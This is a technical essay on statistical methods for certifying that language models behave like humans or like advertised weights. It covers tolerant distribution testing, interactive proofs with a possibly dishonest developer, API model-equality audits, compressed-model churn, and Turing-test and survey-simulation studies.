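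One can test whether an unknown source matches an automaton by choosing a length that the automaton's strings rarely exceed, setting aside longer strings, and running a tolerant tester on the rest. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same approach for language models.

Both papers define the tester as one that accepts whenever the distance is below ε and rejects whenever it is above ε. Because this leaves no gap between the two cases, no tester can meet the definition with a finite number of samples. For a fair coin as the reference and ε = 0.1 in TV distance, the tester would have to accept a coin that lands heads 59.99% of the time and reject one that lands heads 60.01% of the time. Telling these apart with 5% error rates takes about 65 million tosses, and coins even closer to 60% would take more.

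The 2026 proof wrongly concludes that short strings contribute less than ε/3 whenever the total distance is below ε and long strings contribute less than 2ε/3. The 2ε/3 is only an upper limit, so long strings may contribute nothing, and short strings can then contribute almost ε. The 2025 paper is inconsistent, since its algorithm is specified to reject from a distance of 5ε/3 but its theorem states that it rejects from ε. Even the version with a gap between ε and 5ε/3 doesn't follow, because the finite tester inside the algorithm is only required to accept distances up to ε/3.

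Treating all strings longer than the cut-off as a single outcome, "too long", repairs the method. This lowers the TV distance by at most the automaton's probability of producing such a string. With the papers' settings, the test then accepts when the ℓ1 distance is at most ε/3 and rejects when it is at least 5ε/3.

The number of samples needed is still a problem because it grows almost in proportion to the number of strings within the length cut-off. Four possible actions and at most ten steps give 1.4 million strings, while ten tokens from Qwen's vocabulary give more than 10^51. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not been able to try their method on real transformers, the kind of network behind current language models.

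### Why people cannot be queried like models

Nobody can state the probability of their own next word, let alone a whole population's. People can continue a text, but their continuations differ from prefix samples in two ways.

Someone who continues the same half-finished reply twice will remember the first attempt, so the two continuations are not independent. Using a different person each time avoids this but changes the distribution, because a true prefix sample would come only from people who might have written that prefix themselves. Suppose half the workers at a help desk always open with "Sorry" and refuse, while the other half always open with "Sure" and reset the password. In their real calls, "Sure" is always followed by a reset. If the evaluator asks randomly chosen workers to continue a reply that begins with "Sure", some will come from the half that always refuses, and they may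 refuse here too.

Other conditional queries have the same flaw. In the original help-desk example, 50% of people refuse and 5% reset the password, so among those who do one or the other, 91% refuse. If everyone had to choose between these two responses, so would the people who would otherwise have asked a question or called a supervisor. If they all refused, 95% of people would refuse.

If the evaluator could solve these problems, a panel would be most useful for interactions with a few clear steps. Ten steps with four options each give about a million possible outcomes. Price and colleagues note that when one side's probabilities are exact, only the other side needs repeated queries. For this example, the formula L²K/ε² gives about 40,000 single-step human answers at ε = 0.1, or about 200,000 with the logarithmic factor. For ordinary 500-token texts, it gives 500 million.

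This method takes its prefixes from newly sampled interactions. A panel that continues a fixed list of prefixes is easier to organize, but its results apply only to those prefixes. A list of 1,000 prefixes with four options for each next step gives 4,000 possible outcomes. If the evaluator can read the model's probabilities, identity testing takes on the order of 6,300 human answers to certify that the average next-step distance on those prefixes is below 0.1.

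That doesn't limit the distance over a whole interaction, because differences can add up. The TV distance between complete interactions is at most the sum of the average distances at each step, measured on prefixes from human interactions. With ten steps and a limit of 0.1 per step, the sum can reach 1, the largest possible TV distance, so the bound rules out nothing. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.1 overall, the evaluator would need to show an average of at most 0.01 per step. That raises the number of answers needed to on the order of 630,000, and the prefixes would also have to be representative of human interactions in general.

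Fixed prefixes are better suited to rare situations. If callers threaten legal action in one call out of 10,000, an evaluator would have to record about a million calls to see 100 human responses. A panel could start from the threat and provide 100 responses, as long as its members respond as they would in a real call.

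## Letting the developer supply the proof

A developer that has trained an imitator usually has far more human data than an auditor can collect. But the developer also benefits from a favourable verdict, so the auditor can't rely on the developer's word alone. The auditor can instead ask questions that a developer with a false claim would eventually answer wrongly.

In an interactive proof, an auditor exchanges messages with a prover and then accepts or rejects a claim. *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2018) applies this idea to claims about an unknown distribution. The auditor has samples from the distribution, and the prover knows it completely.

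- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, the prover has a way of answering that makes the auditor accept with probability at least 2/3.
- **Soundness:** if the distribution is ε-far from every distribution that fits the claim, the auditor rejects with probability at least 2/3, whatever the prover does.

The prover may lie and has unlimited computing power. Here the prover is the developer, the unknown distribution is the distribution of people's answers, and the developer claims that people answer as the model does.

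Some claims take far fewer samples to check when the developer supplies a proof. Suppose the claim is that people use at most half of the n possible answers. An auditor working alone needs on the order of n/log n samples to check this. If the developer lists the answers that people use, the auditor only has to check whether sampled human answers are on the list. When the truth is 0.1-far from the claim, at least 10% of human answers fall outside any list of n/2 answers, so a sample of 29 will include a missing answer with at least 95% probability.

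### Equality still takes √n samples

A single answer can refute the claim that a list is complete, but not the claim that people give n answers equally often. Chiesa and Gur show that checking the second claim takes on the order of √n/ε² samples however long the developer's proof is, the same order as with no proof. They prove this by turning any such proof into an ordinary uniformity test.

1. Take a proof that works when the auditor has m samples.
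2. An honest developer's messages depend on the distribution and on what the auditor sends. If the claim is true, the distribution is uniform, and the auditor already knows what that looks like.
3. The auditor can therefore play both parts, working out what an honest developer would reply if the claim were true.
4. If people do answer uniformly, this is a normal run with an honest developer, and the auditor accepts. If people are ε-far from uniform, the imagined developer is one of the cheats that soundness covers, and the auditor rejects.

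The auditor now has a uniformity test that uses m samples, doesn't need the developer, and keeps the same error rates, so m can't be below the minimum for uniformity testing. For a million outcomes, ε = 0.1 and error rates of 5%, the auditor still needs at least 30,000 human answers.

Chiesa and Gur state the result for one-message proofs. Herman and Rothblum (2022), in *Verifying The Unseen*, extend it to any exchange of messages and explain that the auditor can't draw any conclusion about the claim until some answer repeats. The argument also works for any other model whose probabilities the auditor can read, because "people match this model" again means that people's answers follow a single known distribution.

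### What the developer's knowledge saves

The developer can help when people are close to the model but not identical to it. In the earlier example with a million equally likely model answers, an auditor working alone needs between 1.9 million and 25 million human answers, before constant factors, to accept a distance of 0.05 and reject one of 0.10. A method from Chiesa and Gur reduces this to about 400,000.

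1. The developer sends a table of how often people give each answer.
2. The auditor computes the distance between the table and the model, and rejects if it is above 0.05. This takes no samples.
3. The auditor uses fresh human answers to test whether people match the table or are at least 0.05 away from it.

If the human distribution is 0.10 from the model's, then by the triangle inequality any table that passes step 2 is at least 0.05 from the human distribution, and step 3 rejects it. Identity testing at ε = 0.05 takes on the order of √n/0.05² samples, which gives the 400,000 samples. Tolerance in step 2 requires no extra samples because the auditor has both lists of probabilities and can calculate the distance between them.

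But an honest developer needs a table accurate to about 0.001, because the basic identity test allows little more error than that. As noted earlier, building one can take on the order of a trillion human answers. A developer with such a table could use it to imitate human answers much better than the model under test does, at least for the prompts it covers.

Sending a million probabilities is also cumbersome. Herman and Rothblum reduce the length of the messages and the auditor's computing time to about √n for properties that don't depend on the outcomes' names, such as entropy or the distance to uniform. These properties depend only on how many outcomes have each probability, and a rough count fits in a short message. Without the developer's help, an auditor needs on the order of n/log n samples to estimate the distance to uniform, or about 72,000 for a million outcomes. Verifying the developer's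 figure takes about √n samples, or 1,000. Both numbers leave out the dependence on precision, and the 1,000 also leaves out logarithmic factors, so the saving could be much smaller.

In the 2022 proof, the honest developer's computing time grows faster than any power of n. *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties* removes that problem. *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (2024) covers properties that do depend on the outcomes' names, but its guarantee holds only against developers who can't break a standard kind of cryptographic hash function. Limiting the developer's computing power in this way doesn't remove the √n minimum if the honest developer's part is easy to compute, because the cheating developer imagined in the simulation argument then stays within the limit.

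### Proving a difference

Proving that people and the model differ takes far fewer samples than proving that they are close. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) gives proofs in which the number of samples doesn't depend on n. Herman and Rothblum had already pointed this out for the uniform distribution. The prover is now someone who wants to show that the model is unlike people, perhaps a critic with a great deal of data.

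1. The auditor secretly tosses a fair coin, then draws a human answer for heads or a model answer for tails.
2. The auditor sends the answer to the critic without revealing its source.
3. The critic guesses the source, and the auditor records whether the guess is right.

The critic has the same task as the judge in the help-desk example. Even with unlimited data and computing power, its best guesses are right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is one half if the distributions are equal.

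To tell equality from a distance of at least 0.1, the auditor has to distinguish a success rate of 50% from one of 55%. With error rates of 5%, this takes about 1,100 rounds and roughly 550 human answers, whether there are a million possible outcomes or a trillion. A tolerant test also needs relatively few rounds, about 4,300 to tell a distance of 0.05 from one of 0.10.

The √n in uniformity testing arises because the tester doesn't know where the distributions differ. The critic does know, and reveals a little of that knowledge with each guess. The critic could instead send a list of all the answers that the model gives too often, and the auditor could count them in fresh samples. Guessing takes much shorter messages than sending the list and reveals less. In one version, the auditor combines several samples in each round, so that an honest critic almost always guesses correctly. The auditor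 already knows how the coin fell, so the auditor gains almost nothing from a correct guess except evidence for the claim.

Canonne and colleagues also consider two provers who each know only one of the distributions, such as a polling firm and the developer. Each prover reports the approximate probability of an answer under its own distribution, and the auditor attributes the answer to the distribution with the higher reported probability.

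### Why the game can't prove closeness

Reversing the default does not change the order of the sample size when an evaluator works alone, but with a prover, the sample size depends on which side has to make its case. The table gives the order of the number of human answers needed for a model with n equally likely answers and fixed distances ε1 and ε2, where ε1 is well below ε2.

| Claim to establish | Auditor alone | With a prover who knows both distributions |
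|---|---|---|
| People match the model, as opposed to being ε2-far | √n | √n |
| The distance is at most ε1, as opposed to at least ε2 | n/log n | √n, up to logarithmic factors |
| The distance is at least ε2, as opposed to at most ε1 | n/log n | A constant |

A developer can't prove that a model is close to human by playing the guessing game and being right only half the time. The developer could get that score by tossing a coin, even if people and the model never give the same answer. Nobody can fake the ability to guess right, so the game can show that the two differ, but a developer who wants the model accepted can pretend not to see a difference.

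A subtler idea is to transform the two distributions so that close pairs become distant and distant pairs become close, and then play the game on the result. Such a transformation exists for distributions produced by programs that the auditor can run on any random input. Canonne and colleagues show that it has no efficient counterpart when the auditor has only samples. If each transformed sample required t original ones, the auditor could verify uniformity with on the order of t samples. By the simulation argument, verifying uniformity takes on the order of √n samples, so t must be at least of order √n.

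A model is a program of this kind and a human population isn't, so the transformation could in principle help prove that two versions of a model are close to each other, but not that either is close to people.

### Checking the developer's own evaluation

Auditors often want a weaker guarantee than a bound on the whole distribution. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, study claims about a single rate, such as the share of a model's replies that graders call harmful. The auditor should accept if the true rate is within ε1 of the claimed rate and reject if it is more than ε2 away. The tolerance gap is g = ε2 − ε1. The simplest version of their proof has four steps.

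1. The auditor collects on the order of 1/g² fresh inputs and sends them to the developer.
2. The developer runs the model on all of them, grades every reply and returns the marks.
3. The auditor rejects if the average mark is too far from the claimed rate.
4. The auditor grades a random selection of the replies, on the order of 1/g of them, and rejects if any of the developer's marks is wrong.

With their thresholds, a developer whose false claim survives step 3 has almost certainly falsified more than a fraction g/4 of the marks, so each check in step 4 has at least a g/4 chance of finding a false mark. For g = 0.02 and a total error of 5%, their analysis gives about 88,000 inputs, and 740 checks are enough. An auditor working alone could use about 18,000 inputs but would have to grade them all. The developer's help cuts the auditor's grading about 25-fold but doesn't reduce the number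 of inputs. Different thresholds would lower the 88,000, but the number of inputs would still be at least on the order of 1/g².

That limit comes from another simulation. Suppose the developer claims a rate of 30% and the true rate is 34%. A cheating developer can reply exactly as an honest one would if the rate were 30%. The auditor can then tell the two cases apart only from its own inputs, and needs on the order of 1/g² of them. Rates near 0 or 1 require fewer inputs. If the developer claims that harmful replies never occur, 150 inputs with no harmful reply rule out a rate above 2% with 95% confidence.

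This division of labour suits audits in which inputs are easy to obtain but grading takes a lot of work. It is less useful for comparing a model's pass rate with people's, because the auditor then has to collect a human answer for every input.

The auditor does even less work when the inputs are synthetic. If a public program generates them from a random seed, the auditor needs to generate only on the order of 1/g of them. The seed can come from a lottery draw held after the developer has fixed the model. The developer then grades one public set of inputs, and any number of auditors can check the grades. However, the certificate covers only generated inputs. The rate on real inputs can differ by as much as the total variation distance between the generated and real inputs. Certifying that distance would be another closeness problem, and Couteau and colleagues point out that their proofs don't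 do it.

### Graders who disagree

The spot check assumes that the auditor and the developer would give every reply the same mark. Human graders often disagree, particularly on questions of safety or ethics. Couteau and colleagues therefore let the two sides' marks differ by any amount on a share ρ of the inputs and by up to γ on the rest. The average disagreement is then at most κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ. For yes-or-no marks with γ = 0, κ is the largest share of replies on which the two sides may disagree.

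The auditor must now count mismatches instead of rejecting at the first one. The developer announces the total of its marks, then splits the inputs into two halves and announces a total for each before learning which half the auditor will examine. They keep splitting the chosen half until one reply is left, which the auditor grades, and they repeat this process many times. If the developer is honest, the share of mismatches is at most about κ. If the claim is false, the error in the total must come from individual marks, and the auditor's random choices lead to a mismatch at least about g − κ of the time. A threshold of g/2 separates the two cases only if g is greater than 2κ.

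Suppose graders disagree on 3% of replies (κ = 0.03) and g is 0.10. The mismatch rate is at most 3% in one case and at least 7% in the other. The sample sizes depend on g − 2κ, which is 0.04 here, so disagreement raises both the number of inputs and the number of replies the auditor grades about sixfold. With an error rate of 5%, the theorem's formulas give 110,000 inputs and 8,200 gradings. An auditor who graded everything alone would need only about 4,600 gradings. With these constants, the developer's help reduces grading only when g is below about 0.056, although a sharper analysis might change that.

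Graders must agree almost perfectly for the gap to be small. With a margin of 2 percentage points, as in the earlier pass-rate example, g can be at most 0.02, so the two sides must agree on more than 99% of replies.

The auditor also has to know κ in advance, because the proof doesn't check it. If the auditor assumes 3% disagreement and the true rate is 6%, a false claim may cause mismatches in only 4% of the checks and pass. Asking the developer for marks to measure κ doesn't help if the developer is dishonest. The certified figure is the average of the developer's marks, and the auditor's own average may differ from it by up to κ.

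### The auditor's own human answers

All these proofs assume that the auditor has independent samples from the right distribution. If the developer supplies the "human" answers, it can generate them with the model, and any test will then find a perfect match. Canonne and colleagues call it deeply unrealistic to expect every buyer of a dataset to already hold √n samples from it. They avoid the problem by proving that two distributions differ, which takes only a handful of trusted samples, but an auditor who has to certify closeness can't do the same.

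The answers in the auditor's sample also have to be written by people. Suppose 30% of the people an auditor recruits ask the model to write their answers. This shrinks the measured distance by 30%, so a model at distance 0.14 from people appears to be at 0.098 and can pass a test with ε = 0.1. Nothing the developer sends can correct the error, since the auditor checks it against the same sample.

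Several of the proofs require the auditor to send samples to the developer, who could train the next model on them. Couteau and colleagues assume that the developer fixes the model before the audit, so their guarantee doesn't cover a later model trained on the auditor's inputs. The samples may also contain people's confidential answers. In *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties*, Du, Tankala and colleagues (2026) ask what an auditor can verify while protecting those people's privacy. They require that adding or removing one person's answer change the probability of any exchange by at most a factor of e^λ, apart from a tiny allowance, so a smaller λ means stronger privacy.

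Strong privacy removes much of the benefit of secret coin tosses. For a single exchange of messages and m samples, Du and colleagues prove that if λ is at most of order 1/√m, the auditor might as well send only random bits. For 100,000 samples, 1/√m is about 0.003. The result holds because a message this private barely depends on which people are in the sample, so a developer who knows the distribution can work out what the auditor would probably have sent. Chiesa and Gur had shown that when the auditor sends only random bits, the number of samples times the length of the messages is at least of the order of the sample size needed without a developer. Strong privacy therefore rules out single exchanges that combine very few samples with short messages.

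Secret coins do help when λ is of order log m, but the protection is then very weak, because the permitted factor e^λ grows as a power of the sample size. Du and colleagues withdrew further claims about private proofs against developers with limited computing power after an error was found.

An auditor can also keep the sample entirely secret until the verdict. Herman gives such a proof for properties that don't depend on the outcomes' names, and Du and colleagues build on it. Again ignoring precision and logarithmic factors, Herman's proof takes about n^(2/3) samples, or 10,000 for a million outcomes, compared with 1,000 for Herman and Rothblum's.

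In *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles*, Biswas, Bun and colleagues (2025) consider even √n samples prohibitive for large domains. They let the auditor make conditional queries like those in the previous section, which reduces the number needed to a power of log n. But people, unlike models, can't answer such queries reliably.

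## What audits of real models show

Researchers who compare real models usually test for a difference on a few hundred answers and pass a model if they find none. Only a few recent studies set a margin for the largest acceptable difference and require evidence that the model is within it.

### Is a provider serving the advertised model?

Many companies run openly published models for paying customers, who cannot see whether the company has compressed or altered a model to save money. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting such changes as a closeness problem. An auditor samples answers from the company and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests the default assumption that the two distributions are equal.

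In their main simulations, models continued 25 snippets of Wikipedia text for up to 50 tokens. Whole continuations may never repeat in a small sample, so the test counts the positions at which two continuations of the same snippet have the same token. If the distributions differ, two continuations from the same source agree at more positions, on average, than two from different sources. With 10 samples per snippet, or 250 from each source, the test detected compressed and watermarked versions with a median power of 77.4%. Its power was much lower against the mildest compression, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The closeness statistic Z, which needs exact repeats, lost power rapidly as the continuations got longer.

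Partial repeats show only how often each token appears at each position. Suppose one source replies "always refuse" or "never reset", each half the time, and another replies "always reset" or "never refuse", also each half the time. Each word is equally common at its position in both sources, so this test can't distinguish them with any amount of data. But the TV distance between them is 1, and their replies state opposite policies.

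In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one provider) across nine providers and four of Meta's Llama models. They found good evidence that 11 differed from Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One provider's version of a small Llama model was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo, an entirely different model.

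The results are much weaker evidence about the 20 endpoints that passed. The researchers repeated each test ten times with a 1% false-alarm rate, and an endpoint passed if fewer than half of the repeats rejected equality. If the repeats are independent, an honest provider would get four rejections only about twice in a million audits, yet an endpoint with four rejections would pass. The study also set no margin, so passing doesn't support any numerical claim of similarity.

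*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied what such audits miss. On smaller models compressed to 8 bits, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to its false-alarm rate of 5%. On larger models, the power fell to about 5% when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version. Mixing answers in this proportion shrinks every difference in probability to a fifth of its size, so the service stays within a TV distance of 0.2 of the genuine model. An auditor with a margin of 0.2 should accept the mixture, while one with a margin of 0.01 might have to reject it. Without a margin, it is unclear whether passing the mixture is a mistake.

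Cai and colleagues also trained text classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version. The classifiers told the original models from their 8-bit versions with 48.7% to 51.7% accuracy, although similar classifiers can tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time. An accuracy of 50% would imply a distance of zero only if no judge could do better, and a trained classifier may be far from the best possible judge. In the earlier comparison of two serving engines, a judge who could read the probabilities would have been right 79% of the time, even though the weights were identical.

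*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that was more sensitive in most of its experiments. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor takes one answer from the provider and 100 from the trusted copy. The auditor scores each answer by how highly the trusted copy ranks its tokens, then records the position of the provider's score among the other 100. If the two models are the same, these positions are uniformly distributed across prompts.

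To measure power, Zhu and colleagues replaced varying shares of the provider's answers, from none to all, and averaged the results. The average power was between 39% and 64% for three models compressed to 4 bits. It was about 5% for 8-bit versions of two of them, Gemma and Mistral, about the same as for a test that ignores the data and rejects 5% of the time.

They also ran the genuine models on a different graphics processor, where their test rejected equality 6–9% of the time. They write that the tests "correctly confirm behavioral equivalence" here. The models may well be equivalent, but the low rejection rate can't confirm it, because the test rejects the 8-bit version of Gemma just as rarely.

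A difference test can also fail a provider for a trivial reason. The partial-repeat test rejected one service's version of Mistral every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, the rejection rate fell to 21%. The distributions did differ, but few customers would care about a missing space. The more recent *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which covers 16 models from 10 families, keeps the same default and describes an auditor who looks for evidence against consistency.

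### Compressed models with nearly equal scores

Developers often describe a compressed model as nearly lossless because its benchmark accuracy is within a fraction of a point of the original's. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examines how strong this evidence is, using 1,707 public comparisons in which a compressed model and its original answered the same benchmark items. The models ranged from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters.

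Singh distinguishes the net change in accuracy from churn, the share of items whose mark changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The median net change was 2.2 percentage points and the median churn was 12%, about five times as large. Some marks had changed in 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two accuracies were exactly equal. In the most extreme case, on a set of 198 geography questions, a model compressed by a volunteer got 34 wrong that the original had got right, and 34 right that the original had got wrong.

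The comparisons covered models from 2023 that volunteers had compressed and versions of Llama 3.1 that a vendor had compressed more recently. For each comparison, Singh ran a difference test and an equivalence test with a 2-point margin.

| | Volunteers | Vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median churn | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median net change | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Equivalence shown | 4.9% | 17.2% |
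| Difference shown | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither shown | 69.2% | 77.7% |

(The last three rows add up to slightly more than 100% because a few comparisons showed both.) The vendor's compressions changed far fewer answers, but a larger share of its comparisons were inconclusive. People chose which models to submit, so these figures describe published evaluations, not compression in general.

Singh then audited published claims that a compressed model is equivalent to its original. A search of method papers, model cards and vendor documents found 17 claims, 16 of which met the study's rules. None came with a margin declared in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six reported a measured result, such as the percentage of the original's accuracy that the compressed model retained. None of the 16 sources had released item-by-item results for the tasks its claim was about,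 so outsiders could not run a paired test.

Small samples were a lesser problem. Five claims gave too little information to assess or used a measure that Singh's method doesn't cover. Ten of the other 11 had enough items for a margin of 2 points, assuming typical churn. The last had 1,838 items, fewer than the 2,010 Singh's formula requires, but it would have had enough if churn were slightly lower. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false.

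### The example with 2,730 items

Singh's main example compares two 4-bit compressions of Qwen2.5-7B on the same 1,000 school mathematics problems. The first scored 74.28% and the second 73.70%, a gap of 0.58 points. But 9.12% of the marks changed from right to wrong between the first version and the second, and 8.54% changed from wrong to right, for a total churn of 17.66%.

For paired marks, the standard deviation is about the square root of the churn, or 0.42 here. With 1,000 items and one run of each method, the standard error is 1.33 points, so a 90% confidence interval extends 2.2 points on either side of the observed gap. That interval can't fit inside margins of ±2 points even if the observed gap is zero. Singh calculates that 2,730 items are needed for an 80% chance of certifying equivalence.

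Singh's figure of 2,730 items is too low. When the true difference is zero, the TOST formula needs β/2, as explained earlier, but Singh uses β. The appendix that derives the formula justifies the one-sided value for α and doesn't discuss β. With β/2, the requirement is about 3,780 items, and 2,730 items give only about a 60% chance of showing equivalence. All of Singh's planning figures should be about 39% higher. This doesn't affect the equivalence tests already run, and the ten claims that had enough items would still have enough because they had many to spare.

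Each compression method uses a sample of text to decide how to round the weights, and Singh repeated the comparison with five different samples. The first method led by 2.2, 1.6, 0.2 and 1.2 points in four runs and trailed by 2.3 in the other. Which method led depended on the sample in five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark that Singh tested. A certificate for a method's average over several runs would therefore not cover each compressed model it produces.

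Net change and churn also bound the TV distance when an outcome consists of an item and its mark. The distance is at least the net change, because the net change is the difference in the probability of one event, a correct mark. It is at most the churn, because giving both models the same items is a coupling, and TV is the smallest chance of disagreement that any coupling can achieve. In the example, the distance lies between 0.006 and 0.177, ignoring sampling error. If each model always gives the same answer to a given question, the distance equals the churn. If the models choose answers at random, the distance can be much lower. For example, if a model gets each item right with probability 0.9, its marks on two independent runs would differ on 18% of items, even though its distance from itself is zero.

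How a benchmark is scored can affect the result more than compression does. Singh scored the same 1,000 responses from a smaller model with two standard rules for extracting the final answer. Accuracy was 23.2% under one rule and 56.6% under the other, largely because the stricter rule rejected answers written with a dollar sign.

### Judges who take the model for a person

In Turing's imitation game, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this test with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform. Each judge talked to both partners at once for up to five minutes. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games with four systems, including ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. For some games, they instructed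 GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 405B to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the human. The 90% intervals use the standard formula for a proportion.

| Machine | Judges | Games | Chosen as human | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | Prolific | 147 | 76% | 70–81% |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | Undergraduates | 107 | 69% | 62–77% |
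| Llama 3.1 with persona | Prolific | 139 | 65% | 58–71% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | Undergraduates | 108 | 45% | 37–53% |
| ELIZA | Prolific | 73 | 27% | 19–36% |
| ELIZA | Undergraduates | 60 | 18% | 10–27% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if judges choose it at a rate not significantly below 50%. They acknowledge that this means confirming a null hypothesis, so judges who guessed at random would pass every machine. They included ELIZA to check that judges could detect a weak imitator, and the judges did. This rules out pure guessing, but a judge who can recognize ELIZA may still miss much smaller differences.

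GPT-4.5 was good at seeming human, but its result is evidence that it didn't behave like the people it was competing with. Judges would pick a perfect imitator as the human half the time, but they picked GPT-4.5 in 73% of games overall, so reversing every verdict would identify the machine 73% of the time. When a judge sees one conversation of each kind, accuracy can exceed 50% by at most the TV distance between the two distributions. The distance here is therefore at least about 0.23, or 0.18 after allowing for sampling error.

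The best case for similarity is Llama 3.1 with undergraduate judges. An equivalence test on how often they chose it as the human would need a margin of about 13 points to succeed, and the researchers had set no margin. They would have needed about 860 games with the model to have an 80% chance of showing that a perfect imitator is within 5 points of 50%. Prolific judges picked it 65% of the time, so the result also depends on who is judging.

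Even a precise result of 50% would mean only that these judges, with these questions, could not tell the model from a human. Judges most often made small talk, which they used in 61% of games, but they were most accurate when they said something strange or tried a standard trick for overriding the model's instructions.

### How many respondents a model is worth

Some researchers use language models to simulate answers to surveys. A model can easily produce a million answers, but if 60% of its answers are "yes" when 40% of people's are, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) propose a way to choose how many simulated answers to use, which requires a set of similar questions that people have already answered.

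1. For each of these questions, collect simulated answers and compute a confidence interval from the first k of them, slightly widened.
2. Count the questions on which the interval misses the average of the human answers.
3. Choose the largest k for which the share of misses, at that k and every smaller one, is at most half the allowed error rate.

The factor of one half allows for sampling error in the human averages. When an interval misses the true human average, the observed average is farther from the interval than the true one about half the time. Otherwise, it may fall inside the interval and hide the miss, so the procedure may detect only about half of the misses.

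For yes-or-no questions, the chosen k can be read as the number of real people inside a hypothetical model that answers each query by asking one of them at random. Huang and colleagues prove that their method recovers this number in that case. A model worth 100 respondents is then typically off by about 5 percentage points on an evenly divided question, as a poll of 100 people would be. A typical error of 1 point would require a model worth 2,500 respondents.

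This method estimates how close the model is to humans, without assuming by default that the two are equal or different. For a single yes-or-no question, the gap in the share of "yes" answers is also the TV distance, so the method indicates the typical distance on questions like those in the calibration set. The guarantee is an average over such questions, and the model may be far off on any particular one. Huang and colleagues tested several models on a survey of social opinions and an educational test, and found that the models' value varied greatly with the subject.

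### Matching effects with a margin

Some studies that use models to predict how people respond to a message or policy now include equivalence tests. These studies compare effects, such as how much reading a message changes people's average answer, usually measured in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, point out that a model can pass such a test without responding to the message at all. If the human effect is 0.05 SD with a standard error of 0.05, its 90% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.13, so a constant prediction of zero passes with a margin of 0.20. The conclusion is valid because zero is within the margin of the human effect, but it doesn't show that the model can simulate people.

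They applied this check to GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from 51 survey experiments, with a margin of 0.20 SD. The middle row gives the expected results for a simulation that doesn't respond to the treatment but has the same random variation as GPT-4's predictions.

| Prediction | Passes, out of 156 | Passes where a constant zero fails |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 72 | 0 |
| No response, with GPT-4's noise | 61.4 | 1.6 |
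| GPT-4 | 58 | 16 |

GPT-4 passed fewer comparisons than a constant prediction of zero. Its predictions still contained information about people, since they had a correlation of 0.81 with the human effects and passed 16 comparisons that zero failed, ten times as many as expected without any response. The number of passes alone would have overstated the model's success on small effects and hidden its success on larger ones.

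The researchers also ran their own preregistered study with Claude Sonnet 5.5. They reconstructed two randomized experiments on climate change in which some participants learned how many others shared a view. In the first, with 4,003 American participants, the message was that 79% of Americans think people in their country should try to fight global warming. In the second, with 3,361 participants in 11 countries, the message gave the figure for the participant's own country. The model received a description of each participant based on their earlier answers, and responded both with and without seeing the message.

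With a margin of 0.10 SD, Sonnet passed three of the four planned tests on people's intentions, such as whether they intended to discuss climate change. An estimate of zero for every effect would have passed all four. The message changed people's beliefs about what others think by 0.351 SD, but it changed the model's stated beliefs by only 0.065 SD. Shao and colleagues chose to emphasize this comparison after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned tests. The strongest similarity claim the study supports is that the model's result was within 0.10 SD of people's in three of the four planned comparisons of intentions. The study doesn't show that the model responds to the message as people do.

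A model can't be certified as close to humans if the human sample is too small, however many answers the model gives. It can pass only if the margin exceeds 1.645 standard errors of the human effect. In an experiment with two equal groups, a margin of 0.20 SD requires more than about 136 people per group, and a margin of 0.10 SD requires more than about 540. In the archive of survey experiments, 63% of the comparisons were too imprecise for any independent prediction to pass at 0.10 SD. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) suggests a margin of 0.05 SD, which would require more than 2,100 people per group.

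Researchers have chosen margins in several other ways. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) compares exam questions written by models with existing ones, using a margin of 0.2 SD partly because 0.1 would need impractically large samples. Only some of the quality criteria met even this wider margin. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) replaces one human annotator with a model and bases the margin on the natural variation among the human annotators. This ties the margin to differences people already tolerate, but careless annotators who often disagree would make it wide. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each result would support. It describes these figures as limits on effect size instead of declarations of equivalence, because nobody had fixed them in advance.

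Studies of annotators also have to decide whether to accept a model that is better than people. *AltRA-Test* (2026) includes simulations of models that label more accurately than humans. A rule that requires a model only to be at least nearly as good as people passes 98.4% of these models, while an equivalence rule with the same margin passes 3.0%. The equivalence rule is too strict for hiring an annotator but right for certifying an imitator, because the safety argument depends on the model doing what people would do.

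### What equal averages and fooled judges leave untested

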